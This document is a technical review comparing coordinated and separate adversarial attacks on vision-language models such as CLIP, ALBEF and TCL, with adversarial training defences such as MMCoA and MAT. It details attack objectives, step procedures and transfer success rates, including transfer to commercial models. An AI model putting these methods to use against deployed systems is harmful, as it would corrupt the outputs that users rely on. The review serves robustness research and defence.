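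The angles also spread so widely because, near the clean input, moving the embedding in one direction increases the distance as much as moving it in the opposite direction. A search that alters only the image can therefore settle on either direction, and so can one that alters only the text. If each picks at random, they work against each other about half the time. When an attack instead raises the loss on the correct label, the gradient determines the sign at first order. So evidence that separate attacks on embeddings conflict does not show that separate attacks on a classification loss conflict to the same degree. Moving the embedding farther also does not always do more harm, since some directions may not affect the answer.

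### How strongly do trained models combine their modalities?

Any model that matches images to captions must have a cross-modal term, because if its score were an image part plus a text part, it would rank the captions in the same order for every image. A classifier that labels video clips from sound and picture does not need one, and the additive model that Yang and colleagues analyse is in common use. They note that their theory does not extend to transformers that mix the two modalities inside the network, because both inputs then influence every internal representation.

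A model that can combine its modalities may not learn to do so. Hessel and Lee devised a way to remove the interaction between modalities from a trained model's predictions. They run the model on every pairing of test images and texts, then replace each real pair's score with the text's average score over all images, plus the image's average score over all texts, minus the overall average. The result is the closest additive approximation to the model on those inputs.

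Removing the interaction between modalities lowered the accuracy of the transformer LXMERT by 30 and 19 percentage points on two question-answering datasets built to require both modalities. On seven other tasks, such as judging the intent of Instagram posts or the sentiment of tweets, removing it often reduced accuracy little or not at all, even for models that could represent the interaction. Hessel and Lee published these results in 2020, and the models have changed a great deal since. Their test also measures how much interactions contribute to accuracy on average over real, unperturbed images and texts. An attacker chooses the direction of each change, and may find a pair of directions in which the interaction is large even though it hardly matters for ordinary inputs.

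Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) deliberately looked for such directions in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*. Their "decoupling" attack is designed to break the link a model has formed between its modalities, and every model they tested was vulnerable to it. They identify the fusion step as a key weakness and found that traditional adversarial training did not protect it sufficiently. Where fusion makes one modality's effect depend on the other, the cross-modal term is large, and a defence trained on separately computed changes is most likely to have missed the worst pairs.

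## How are image and text attacks coordinated, and how much stronger are they?

Coordinated attacks on image-text models usually succeed more often than attacks that alter the image and the caption separately, but much of the advantage seems to come from better image attacks rather than from the coordination itself. Most of this research builds on Co-Attack, a sequential attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to keep the image and text changes from cancelling each other out.

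### Co-Attack's two objectives

For a model with one combined embedding, such as ALBEF, Co-Attack starts from the original photograph $v$ and caption $t$. BERT-Attack replaces one token and keeps the caption $t'$ that moves the combined embedding $E(v,t')$ furthest from $E(v,t)$. PGD then takes ten steps to find an altered image $v'$, within 2/255 per pixel value, that maximises

$$D\big(E(v',t'),\,E(v,t')\big)+\alpha\, D\big(E(v',t'),\,E(v,t)\big)$$

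Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two embeddings differ, and $\alpha$ is a weight that Zhang and colleagues set to 3. The left-hand term measures how far the image change moves the embedding once the caption has changed. The right-hand term, the coupling term, measures how far the two changes together move the embedding from that of the clean pair.

The coupling term determines the direction of the image perturbation relative to the text change, which separate attacks leave to chance. The new caption has already moved the embedding away from the clean pair, and the coupling term increases fastest when the image perturbation moves it further in the same direction.

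CLIP gives the image and the caption an embedding each, $E_v$ and $E_t$, so Co-Attack maximises a different sum:

$$D\big(E_v(v'),\,E_v(v)\big)+\alpha\, D\big(E_v(v'),\,E_t(t')\big)$$

The left-hand term pushes the image's embedding away from its clean position, and the coupling term pushes it away from the altered caption. The geometry is now reversed. If a matching image and caption started at the same point and moved distances $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\gamma$ to each other, they would end up

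$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\gamma}$$

apart. This distance is greatest when they move in opposite directions, whereas two changes to ALBEF's combined embedding do most when they move it in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 5 for the coupling term. Any weight above zero made the attack stronger, and weights from 1 upwards gave similar results. For ALBEF, the attack is still sequential at a weight of zero, because PGD perturbs the image with the altered caption already in place. The improvement on ALBEF therefore comes from the coupling term rather than the order of the steps. For CLIP, a weight of zero removes the caption from the objective, which leaves separate attacks on image and text.

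### When altering both inputs works worse than altering one

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on two tasks. In visual entailment, a model classifies a picture as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or doing neither, and they tested only pairs in which the picture supports the sentence. In text retrieval, the model ranks thousands of captions by how well they fit a photograph, and the figures below are for the top-ranked caption. Flickr30K and COCO are collections of photographs, with about five captions per photograph. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives.

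| Model and task | Image only | Both, separate | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, visual entailment | 77.30% | 70.57% | 79.27% |
| TCL, visual entailment | 72.47% | 66.46% | 76.43% |
| CLIP, retrieval on Flickr30K | 56.20% | 64.00% | 73.80% |
| ALBEF, retrieval on Flickr30K | 66.10% | 65.70% | 70.60% |
| ALBEF, retrieval on COCO | 54.30% | 60.54% | 58.84% |

On entailment, Co-Attack beats the separate attack by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it beats the image-only attack by only 2 points on ALBEF and 4 on TCL. Most of its advantage over the separate attack comes from avoiding a separately chosen word change that weakens the attack. An attacker could get most of the same gain by perturbing only the image.

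The gain is larger for CLIP. It grows further under a stricter test that counts an attack as successful only if it pushes every correct caption out of the top ten. On that test, the separate attack succeeds on 52.9% of images and Co-Attack on 74.9%. On COCO, however, Co-Attack does slightly worse than the separate attack against ALBEF, although Zhang and colleagues write that it outperforms every baseline. They don't explain why it does worse, but one possible reason is that Co-Attack maximises a distance between embeddings, and a larger distance need not produce a worse ranking.

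The entailment results seem to contradict the same paper's earlier experiments, in which altering both inputs separately always worked better than altering only one. On ALBEF, for example, the best separate attack on both inputs succeeded on 52.72% of entailment pairs, compared with 42.28% for the image alone and 33.17% for the sentence alone. But those earlier attacks moved the model's embedding without regard to the answer, while the attacks in the table above directly targeted the model's scores for the three answers.

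Targeting the scores raises the image attack's success rate from 42% to 77%. Once the altered image has produced a wrong answer, changing the sentence can only leave the answer wrong or make it right again. If the separate attack used the same altered images as the image-only attack, the new sentences must have restored the right answer for at least 6.7% of the pairs. An attack on embeddings fails much more often with the image alone, so changing the sentence too has more chances to help. Even if the angles between the two changes were evenly spread, two changes of equal length would together move the embedding a shorter distance than one alone only a third of the time.

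Small changes aimed at the answer scores should rarely conflict, so the harmful combination still needs explaining. But replacing a word is a larger change, because the model then evaluates a different sentence from the one the image perturbation was designed to make it reject.

### Better image attacks or better coordination?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, reran the separate attack and Co-Attack, and also reported results with only one input altered. On CLIP with Flickr30K, the separate attack succeeded on 79.75% of images and Co-Attack on 93.25%, a difference of 13.5 points. Co-Attack was also stronger when only the image was altered, succeeding on 87.73% of images compared with 70.92% for the separate attack, a difference of 16.8 points.

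This is because the separate attack's objective is to move the image's embedding away from its original position, in whatever direction PGD finds, while Co-Attack's is to move it away from a caption, which is what matters in a retrieval test. An uncoordinated attack can also push the image away from the *original* caption while BERT-Attack alters the caption separately. This would be a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of coordination, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues compare Co-Attack with it.

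The choice of embedding also distorts the comparison. In Lu and colleagues' main results on TCL, Co-Attack succeeds less often than the separate attack (77.94% against 84.72%), but the separate attack targeted the individual image and text embeddings, while Co-Attack targeted the combined one. When both targeted the combined embedding, the separate attack succeeded on only 61.96% of images, 16 points below Co-Attack. Changing the separate attack's target therefore made a larger difference, about 23 points, than coordination did.

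### Set-level guidance

Lu and colleagues focused mainly on transfer, where an attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Both existing attacks transferred badly. Co-Attack fooled ALBEF on 77.16% of images, but the same altered inputs fooled TCL on only 15.21%.

Lu and colleagues traced many of these failures to the fact that one photograph has several correct captions. Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one of them. On the model used to compute the attack, this often moves the image away from the other captions too, but another model arranges its embeddings differently, so the image may still match one of them there. Of the altered images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, 50.5% matched one of the other captions on TCL.

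Their set-level guidance attack, SGA, pushes the image away from all its captions at once. It has three steps:

1. BERT-Attack alters each of the photograph's captions, about five, to make it less similar to the clean photograph.
2. PGD alters the photograph to make it less similar to all the altered captions. At each step it resizes the image to five scales, from half to one and a half times its original size, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions.
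3. BERT-Attack returns to the original caption and alters it again, this time to make it less similar to the altered photograph.

With cosine similarity between the image embedding $f_I$ and the text embedding $f_T$, the image step minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\cos\big(f_I(v'_s),\, f_T(t'_i)\big)$$

over the captions $i$ and the scales $s$. SGA is still a sequential attack in which each step holds the other modality fixed, but the image step now has many targets instead of one.

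SGA raised the attack success rate from 77.16% to 97.24% on ALBEF and from 93.25% to 99.08% on CLIP. Transfer from ALBEF to TCL rose from 15.21% to 45.42%, and the share of images that drifted back to another caption on TCL fell to 28.9%. Transfer between different kinds of model improved less. From ALBEF to CLIP, SGA reached 33.38%, only slightly above the separate attack's 31.17%.

Lu and colleagues then removed parts of SGA and measured transfer from ALBEF to TCL. Using one scale instead of five reduced success from about 46% to 34%, and using one caption instead of five reduced it to 40%. Both versions still outperformed Co-Attack, so something else must contribute, perhaps SGA's use of the individual embeddings. Starting with the image instead of the caption made almost no difference. Adding another image and caption step raised success by 3 percentage points and doubled the computation.

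SGA is also strong when it alters only the images. It succeeded on 90.82% of images against ALBEF, 96.00% against TCL and 94.11% against CLIP. On all three models, it did better than Co-Attack did when altering both images and captions.

### Repeating the comparison in 2026

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the usual budgets of 2/255 and one word. The table shows its results alongside Lu and colleagues' for text retrieval on Flickr30K, again counting only the top-ranked caption.

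| Attack computed on → tested on | Lu and colleagues: separate | Lu and colleagues: Co-Attack | Ren and colleagues: separate | Ren and colleagues: Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → ALBEF | 65.69% | 77.16% | 69.45% | 69.86% |
| TCL → TCL | 84.72% | 77.94% | 85.46% | 87.88% |
| CLIP → CLIP | 79.75% | 93.25% | 78.65% | 91.66% |
| ALBEF → TCL | 17.60% | 15.21% | 18.55% | 18.65% |
| ALBEF → CLIP | 31.17% | 23.60% | 29.82% | 29.57% |
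| CLIP → ALBEF | 9.59% | 10.57% | 9.70% | 10.32% |

The 13-point gain on CLIP is the only large difference that appears in both runs. In Ren and colleagues' run, the gain on ALBEF is less than half a point, and coordination makes almost no difference to transfer. Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack transferred much worse than the separate attack from ALBEF to CLIP, but this disadvantage is absent from Ren and colleagues' run.

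Even the gain on CLIP varies with the data and the implementation. On COCO, Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack raised the success rate from 68.52% with the separate attack to 97.98%, while Ren and colleagues found a rise from 91.68% to 97.86%. The separate attack's success rate differs by 23 points between the two runs, while Co-Attack's is nearly the same. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports the same COCO figures as Lu and colleagues, so it doesn't provide a third independent measurement.

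Ren and colleagues also questioned SGA's third step, which alters the caption again, against the altered image. This step reduced the similarity of image and caption on ALBEF, the model used to compute the attack. But leaving it out improved transfer to two versions of CLIP, from 32.39% to 35.71% on one and from 35.12% to 42.82% on the other. Leaving it out had mixed effects on two later attacks derived from SGA. So fitting the image and caption changes more closely to each other on one model can make them less effective on another. Wang, Ren and colleagues found something similar for the pixels of a single image.

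Their own attack, SimVLA, has no third step. BERT-Attack replaces the word whose removal most changes the caption's own embedding, while SimVLA replaces the word whose removal makes the caption differ most from the photograph. Choosing the word this way raised the success rate from 41.60% to 52.52% in transfer from ALBEF to CLIP. Because the photograph is still clean at this point, the improvement comes from using it to guide the text attack, not from coordinating two perturbations. Co-Attack's image step benefits similarly from having a caption to push the image away from.

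The order of the steps mattered more for SimVLA than for SGA, at least on some models. In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP, altering the text first gave 52.52% and altering the image first gave 41.60%. In transfer to TCL, the figures were 63.65% and 62.44%. Lu and colleagues had tested the order only in transfer to TCL, which may be why they saw no effect.

### Later attacks

The attacks have kept improving. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed each attack on CLIP and averaged its success rate across three other models and both retrieval directions. Co-Attack averaged 23.29%, SGA 29.40%, SimVLA 41.79% and their own attack, RAO, 56.16%. RAO mostly improves the search within each modality. For the caption, it tries replacements at every position instead of first picking one important word, and compares each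 candidate with five regions of the photograph as well as with the whole. For the image, it combines gradients from earlier steps in random proportions to find directions that PGD would miss.

Shen and colleagues show that altering both inputs helps, but they don't test whether the changes need to be coordinated. In transfer from CLIP to TCL, RAO succeeded on 13.91% of images with only the image altered, 20.13% with only the text altered and 33.83% with both. If the image and text attacks succeeded independently, the combined attack would succeed on about 31.2%, only 2.6 points below the actual figure. In the other retrieval direction, the same calculation gives 51.5%, and the actual figure is 53.0%. These results show no sign of a large gain beyond the attacks' separate effects. However, success rates are a crude way to detect interaction, because two changes may each be too weak to cause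 an error and still cause one together.

Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the sequential steps with perturbations of both inputs guided by a shared loss. Their attack targets visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. They first trained a substitute model to give each picture and question a joint embedding close to that of the correct answer. At each step, the attack computes gradients for both inputs from one loss, the similarity between the joint embedding and the answer. It updates the image with a PGD step. For the question, it adjusts the probability of each vocabulary word at each position using Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradients pass through a random choice of words. Additional terms penalise questions that are unnatural or differ too much in meaning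 from the original.

The attack was effective against models it had not been computed on. It changed the answers to 94.3% of questions for ViLT, a 2021 model that processes image and text in one network, and 91.0% for BLIP, a later model that can also generate captions. Co-Attack changed 35.13% and 14.24%, less than the best image-only attack (65.20% and 25.04%). But Ramesh Babu and colleagues' attack also used a different substitute model, an image budget of 8/255 and no fixed limit on the number of words changed. They did not test a version that computed the image and text changes separately, so the comparison does not show how much the shared loss contributed.

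### Current vision-language models

Direct comparisons between separate and coordinated attacks still rely on models from the generation of CLIP and ALBEF, which date from 2021. Newer systems combine an image encoder with a large language model and answer in text. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes these systems produce text chosen by the attacker, and reports that removing any one of the text attack, the image attack or their joint optimisation weakened it.

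Ren and colleagues tested transfer to newer systems on a larger scale. They computed attacks on ALBEF, gave the altered photographs and captions to several commercial models, and asked whether each pair matched. SimVLA succeeded on 56.40% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 45.16% with GPT-5.5, compared with 49.70% and 41.03% for SGA. The tests did not include Co-Attack or the separate attack, so it is unknown whether coordination makes any difference on these models.

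An attack's ranking on models from 2021 may be a poor guide to its ranking on recent ones. DRA and SA-AET, two elaborate extensions of SGA that also use intermediate versions of the altered image, transfer better than SGA from ALBEF to CLIP. But on GPT-5.4 they do much worse than SGA, with 32.20% and 31.50%.

It is also unclear how many of the successes against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are real errors. The attacks may replace a word with any other, regardless of meaning, so the test may count a correct "no match" as a successful attack. Ren and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.95 between the original words and SimVLA's replacements, but opposites such as "left" and "right" can also score highly on such measures. More capable models may be more likely to notice that a changed word has made a caption false.

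## Does training on perturbed images and texts make vision-language models more robust?

Training on both altered images and altered captions protects vision-language models against attacks on both inputs better than training on altered images alone. Coordinating the two changes seems to account for little of that gain. In the most detailed experiment so far, pushing the image away from a caption during the image attack matters. The order of the two attacks makes almost no difference, and random word edits work nearly as well as adversarial ones.

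### Earlier training methods

Adversarial training of image-text models began as a way to raise ordinary accuracy. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, introduced VILLA, which adds small changes to the word embeddings of a text and to the features that an object detector extracts from regions of an image. VILLA perturbs one modality at a time and adds the two losses:

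$$\max_{\|\delta_v\|\le\epsilon} L(v+\delta_v,\,t)\;+\;\max_{\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon} L(v,\,t+\delta_t)$$

Here $v$ and $t$ are the region features and the word embeddings. An additional term penalises changes in the probabilities the model gives each answer. On a test of questions about photographs, VILLA raised the accuracy of UNITER, a leading model at the time, from 72.70% to 73.59%. Perturbing only the text or only the image gave 73.50% in each case. Gan and colleagues had expected more benefit from perturbing both, because the training examples would be more diverse. With a larger model and a harder reasoning test, perturbing both gave 65.18%, compared with 64.63% for text alone and 64.51% for images alone. All these scores are for clean inputs, so they don't measure how well each scheme protects against an attacker.

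The best-known defences for CLIP perturb only the image. TeCoA uses PGD to make an image match the text of its class ("a photo of a dog") less well than the texts of other classes, then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed image to the correct text. FARE trains the image encoder, without using any text, to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore describes TeCoA as supervised and FARE as unsupervised. Both serve as baselines for methods that also perturb the text.

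### MMCoA: one altered input per example

Zhou and colleagues call their one-at-a-time method MMCoA, for multimodal contrastive adversarial training. Let $f$ and $g$ be CLIP's image and text encoders, let $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ be cosine similarity, and let $\tau$ be a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A prime marks an altered input. For an image $v$ of class $y$ and the texts $t_k$ of all the classes, the two losses are

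$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\frac{e^{\langle f(v'),\,g(t_y)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(v'),\,g(t_k)\rangle/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\frac{e^{\langle f(v),\,g(t'_y)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(v),\,g(t'_k)\rangle/\tau}}$$

MMCoA updates both encoders using two losses, each with a weight of 0.5. The image loss matches the altered image with the clean text of its class, and the text loss matches the clean image with the altered text.

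Zhou and colleagues considered two other designs. They rejected the first, which would pull each altered input toward its own clean version, because it does not connect images with texts. The second would match the altered image with the altered text, which they say "offers no useful guidance". This second objection makes some sense for their text attack. Every text has the form "This is a photo of a [class]", so BERT-Attack mostly replaces the class name, and the model may learn to match a picture of a cat with some other word. But MMCoA's text loss has the same risk, since it matches a clean picture of a cat with the replacement word. The objection therefore does not favour one-at-a-time training over training on altered pairs.

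The main tests allow a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value and a change of one token in the text. The table shows what each loss contributes when Zhou and colleagues train and test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Loss used in training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
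| Image loss | 53.47% | 32.64% | 13.42% | 9.93% |
| Text loss | 51.54% | 3.14% | 50.75% | 8.01% |
| Both | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

The two losses together score much higher than either alone because each mainly protects the modality it perturbs, and a model with one unprotected input fails when an attacker alters both. The 30.02% is also close to what one would expect from the single-input results. If surviving one attack did not affect an image's chance of surviving the other, the combined figure would be 46.58% × 41.34% ÷ 67.79%, or 28.4%. MMCoA reaches this level without training on any pair in which both inputs are altered.

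The ablation probably makes the image loss look weaker than it is. TeCoA uses a loss of the same form, with a learning rate and training length tuned for it, and scored 41.47% under the image attack and 11.96% under the combined attack on images and text. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the image loss in the ablation scored 8.72% under the combined attack, TeCoA 19.80%, and MMCoA 39.19%. TeCoA is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, adding the text loss improves accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet and 19 on Tiny ImageNet.

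The attack on both inputs perturbs each one separately, so these results cannot establish how robust MMCoA is to coordinated perturbations. PGD alters the image against the clean text, while BERT-Attack moves the text away from its own clean embedding. For the model trained with the text loss, this combination was weaker than the image attack alone (8.01% accuracy against 3.14%), so it did not measure the model's worst-case accuracy.

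### New datasets and a coordinated attack

Much of MMCoA's advantage over TeCoA disappears on datasets it wasn't trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on 14 other datasets, including photographs of food, pets, aircraft and textures. Under the attack on both inputs, MMCoA averaged 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%, a far smaller gap than on ImageNet.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to recognize particular replacements for particular class names. The ImageNet test uses the same thousand class names as the training, but a new dataset has new ones. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that no method significantly improved CLIP's resistance to text attacks on the new datasets. They also found that the text attack grows stronger as the number of classes rises. It lowered the original CLIP's accuracy from 88.56% to 79.74% with ten classes, and from 59.16%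 to 13.65% with a thousand.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their trained models against Co-Attack, which is sequential.

| Dataset | Separate attack: TeCoA | Separate attack: MMCoA | Co-Attack: TeCoA | Co-Attack: MMCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.53% | 84.52% | 85.58% | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.34% | 55.13% | 48.13% | 60.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.80% | 39.19% | 17.94% | 22.88% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, Co-Attack lowers accuracy less than the separate attack does. The original CLIP keeps 39.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Co-Attack but only 11.65% under the separate attack. This is probably because Co-Attack increases distances between embeddings, while PGD in the separate attack directly targets the choice of class. Co-Attack is therefore not a harder test of a defence than the separate attack on these datasets.

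On Tiny ImageNet, however, Co-Attack lowers MMCoA's accuracy from 39.19% to 22.88%, and its lead over TeCoA shrinks from 19 points to 5. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that perturbing one modality at a time in training leaves a model vulnerable to coordinated attacks, but it comes from one dataset, and the two attacks differ in their objectives as well as in coordination. Zhou and colleagues also used Co-Attack to test the ImageNet-trained models on COCO retrieval. MMCoA ranked a correct caption first for 13.22% of photographs, compared with 10.94% for TeCoA. In finding the right photograph for a caption, the two were nearly equal, at 7.39% for MMCoA and 7.40% for TeCoA.

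### MAT: training on altered pairs

Waseda and colleagues train on pairs in which both inputs are altered. Their method, MAT (multimodal adversarial training), uses sequential perturbation. For CLIP, each training step works as follows:

1. BERT-Attack replaces one token of the caption to lower its cosine similarity to the clean photograph.
2. PGD takes two steps of 1/255, within a budget of 2/255, to lower the photograph's similarity to the altered caption.
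3. The training program updates both encoders so that the altered photograph matches its altered caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch, and the reverse.

The attacks in steps 1 and 2 lower the similarity of a single pair, while the training loss in step 3 compares all 128 pairs in a batch. Waseda and colleagues simplified the attacks this way to save time. Testing BERT-Attack's replacements against the full loss increased the time per training step from 9 seconds to 461. For ALBEF and BLIP, they used PGD to raise the full training loss, because each PGD step needs only one gradient.

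The main text and the experiments on attack order both describe MAT as attacking the two modalities in sequence. In a summary in the appendix, however, the image attack uses the clean caption instead of the altered one, which would make the perturbations separate. This is probably a notation error, since the same summary also has the text attack raising the similarity instead of lowering it.

Waseda and colleagues tested MAT mainly against SGA, a sequential attack that pushes a photograph away from all its captions. Their closest baseline adapts TeCoA to retrieval. It trains both encoders but perturbs only the photographs, using ten PGD steps to push each one away from its caption. The table gives the share of photographs for which the model still ranks a correct caption first.

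| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Image-only adversarial training | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 0.6% | 27.5% | 36.4% |
| CLIP, COCO | 0.1% | 9.6% | 17.7% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 2.5% | 35.5% | 47.1% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 1.0% | 14.2% | 31.2% |
| BLIP, COCO | 1.2% | 20.2% | 31.3% |

FARE scored 27.1% and 9.1% with CLIP on the two datasets, about the same as the adapted TeCoA. MAT leads image-only training by 8 to 17 points across three models that combine image and text differently. A stronger image attack during training cannot explain the lead on CLIP, since MAT uses two PGD steps and the adapted TeCoA uses ten.

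Tests that alter one input at a time help explain the lead. When PGD altered the images, CLIP trained with MAT scored 77.4% on Flickr30K and CLIP trained on altered images alone scored 77.7%. When BERT-Attack altered the captions, the two models scored 72.2% and 64.7%, respectively. CLIP with ordinary training scored 75.4% against the same text attack, so image-only adversarial training had made the model more vulnerable to changed words. MAT recovered most of that loss and kept the protection against altered images. The results support perturbing the text during training, but they do not test whether coordinating the text and image perturbations helps.

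### Which part of the coordination matters?

The most useful evidence comes from the variants of MAT that Waseda and colleagues trained on Flickr30K. The table again shows how often CLIP ranks a correct caption first.

| Training attack | Clean | Under SGA | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT: text, then image | 83.7% | 37.5% | 8.8 |
| Image attack ignores the caption | 90.6% | 16.2% | 8.5 |
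| Text attack ignores the photograph | 83.4% | 33.3% | 8.7 |
| Image, then text | 84.4% | 36.3% | 8.8 |
| Text, image, then text again | 83.9% | 38.1% | 14.0 |
| Random word edits, then image | 86.2% | 35.5% | 3.6 |
| MAT with ten PGD steps | 79.9% | 38.5% | 17.2 |

The column labels in Waseda and colleagues' version of this table appear to be swapped. It lists CLIP's 92.1% after ordinary training as image retrieval, while their main results and appendix list it as text retrieval. The figures above use the main results' labels. MAT scores 37.5% in this table and 36.4% in the main results, so differences of about one point are too small to interpret.

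The biggest drop comes from changing the image attack's objective so that PGD ignores the caption and only moves the image's embedding away from its original position. The resulting model scores 16.2%, 11 points below the model trained on perturbed images alone. Perturbing both inputs therefore does not guarantee more robustness than perturbing one, because the quality of the image attack matters more.

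Part of this drop may come from the short training attack rather than from the caption. An attack that only moves an embedding away from its clean position starts from a zero gradient, and two steps give it little chance to recover. The model's clean score of 90.6%, close to the 92.1% from ordinary training, also suggests that the training attack was mild. FARE uses a similar attack with ten steps and reached 27.1% under SGA. But FARE differs from this variant in other ways, so separating the effect of a poor target from that of a short search would require a ten-step version of the variant.

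The other choices matter much less. Reversing the order lowers the score by 1.2 points, about the same as the difference between the two reported scores for MAT. A second text attack adds 0.6 points but makes each training step 59% slower.

The random edits come from EDA, a simple program that replaces words with synonyms and inserts, deletes or swaps words at random. EDA uses neither the photograph nor the model, yet training with it surprisingly scores only 2 points lower than training with BERT-Attack, and takes less than half as long. It even scores slightly higher than training with the BERT-Attack variant that ignores the photograph. Waseda and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change only one token has so few options that simple edits cover most of them. EDA may also change several words of a long caption, so it can expose the model to a wider range of texts than a one-word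 attack.

For this model and this attack, then, the image perturbation needs a caption to push the image away from, but the attacker does not seem to need to choose that caption carefully. The text perturbation hardly needs to depend on the image.

The variants omit the most direct test of coordination, in which PGD would push the photograph away from the *clean* caption, BERT-Attack would push the caption away from the *clean* photograph, and the model would train on the two altered inputs together. The perturbations would be separate but each would have a good objective, so the difference between this model's score and MAT's would measure the value of coordination alone.

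MAT differs from the missing variant only in its image step, because it already computes its text change against the clean photograph. The reversed version differs only in its text step, because it already computes its image change against the clean caption. The reversed version scored 36.3%, and no change to the text attack in these experiments lowered the score by more than about 4 points. The missing variant would therefore probably score in the mid-thirties, which would make coordination worth a few points at most, though this is a guess until someone trains it.

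### More captions help more than more coordination

MAT uses only one of the captions available for each photograph. When Waseda and colleagues added the other four during training, CLIP's score under SGA rose from 36.4% to 45.6% on Flickr30K and from 17.7% to 21.3% on COCO. On Flickr30K, the extra captions helped about as much as switching from image-only training to MAT. One reason may be that SGA targets all the captions, so training on all of them is closer to the test conditions.

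New images can also help. The best result for ALBEF on Flickr30K came from using an image generator to make variations of each photograph, guided by its caption. This raised the score from 47.1% to 55.2%. On COCO, the same method gained only 2 points, and images generated from the caption alone lowered ALBEF's score from 31.2% to 25.3%. Waseda and colleagues attribute such failures to generated images that differ too much from real photographs.

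They argue that these methods work because a photograph has many valid descriptions and a description fits many photographs. A controlled experiment on COCO gives only modest support to this explanation. A model trained with MAT on 30,000 pairs scored 10.8% under the SGA attack. Adding 60,000 generated images and 60,000 extra captions as new one-to-one pairs raised this to 15.5%. Using the same material instead to give each original photograph several captions and each original caption several images raised it to 16.3%. Most of the gain under attack therefore came from the extra data. The one-to-many pairing mattered more on clean inputs, where it added 4.4 points.

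### What the protection costs

Training for robustness lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but perturbing the text does not always make the loss worse. After ordinary training on Flickr30K, CLIP ranks a correct caption first for 92.1% of clean photographs. MAT lowers this to 84.6% and image-only adversarial training to 83.1%. On COCO, image-only training does better than MAT, at 58.0% against 55.8%, while ordinary training reaches 66.6%. For ALBEF on Flickr30K, MAT lowers accuracy by 7.5 points and image-only training by 4.1. FARE has the lowest clean scores with CLIP, 75.9% on Flickr30K and 45.2% on COCO, partly because it does not learn from the captions and so misses the improvement that ordinary training brings.

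MMCoA raises CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.16% to 67.79%. The original CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, though, and ordinary training on clean ImageNet data also raises its accuracy, to 64.57%. Averaged over all 15 datasets, clean accuracy falls from 63.05% for the original CLIP to 54.62% with MMCoA and 54.18% with ordinary training on ImageNet. Most of MMCoA's loss therefore seems to come from specialising in ImageNet rather than from the adversarial examples.

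Perturbing the text can also be wasted effort. In image captioning, the model receives only a photograph, so an attacker has no text to alter. Waseda and colleagues trained BLIP to caption COCO photographs and scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Under attack, the model scored 35.5 with ordinary training, 74.4 with MAT and 77.8 with FARE. MAT scored higher than FARE only when the four extra human captions were added to its training, which raised its score to 83.6. FARE did not have those captions, so the higher score reflects better training data rather than a better choice of perturbations.

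Results were mixed on visual grounding, in which ALBEF has to find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Under SGA, MAT beat image-only training on two of the three test sets, by 1.6 and 2.2 points, but lost by 0.6 points on the third. Waseda and colleagues nevertheless write that MAT is the most effective method here too.

### One encoder or both?

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* tests whether a defence needs both modalities by retraining CLIP's encoders one at a time. It uses the Facebook Hateful Memes dataset, in which a model has to judge whether a picture and its caption together amount to hate speech. CLIP's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 75.0 on clean memes to 61.1 under PGD on both inputs.

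The paper's PGD results do not support its conclusion that complete recovery requires retraining both encoders. With both inputs altered, the score was 71.4 after retraining both encoders, 71.8 after retraining only the image encoder and 70.8 after retraining only the text encoder, all below 75.0. Under one-step FGSM attacks, retraining both encoders did help, with a score of 69.9 against 62.1 and 64.1 after retraining only one. But FGSM did more damage than PGD to the models with one retrained encoder, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of gradient masking, so the FGSM advantage is also weak evidence for the paper's conclusion.

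### Newer defences

Much of the work since 2025 has returned to perturbing only images, but makes better use of text to guide the perturbation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduced QT-AFT, which uses detailed captions to direct the image attack during training. The paper argues that training without text poorly reflects real attacks, which use text to direct the image perturbation. This agrees with the finding from MAT's variants that the image attack needs a caption as its target.

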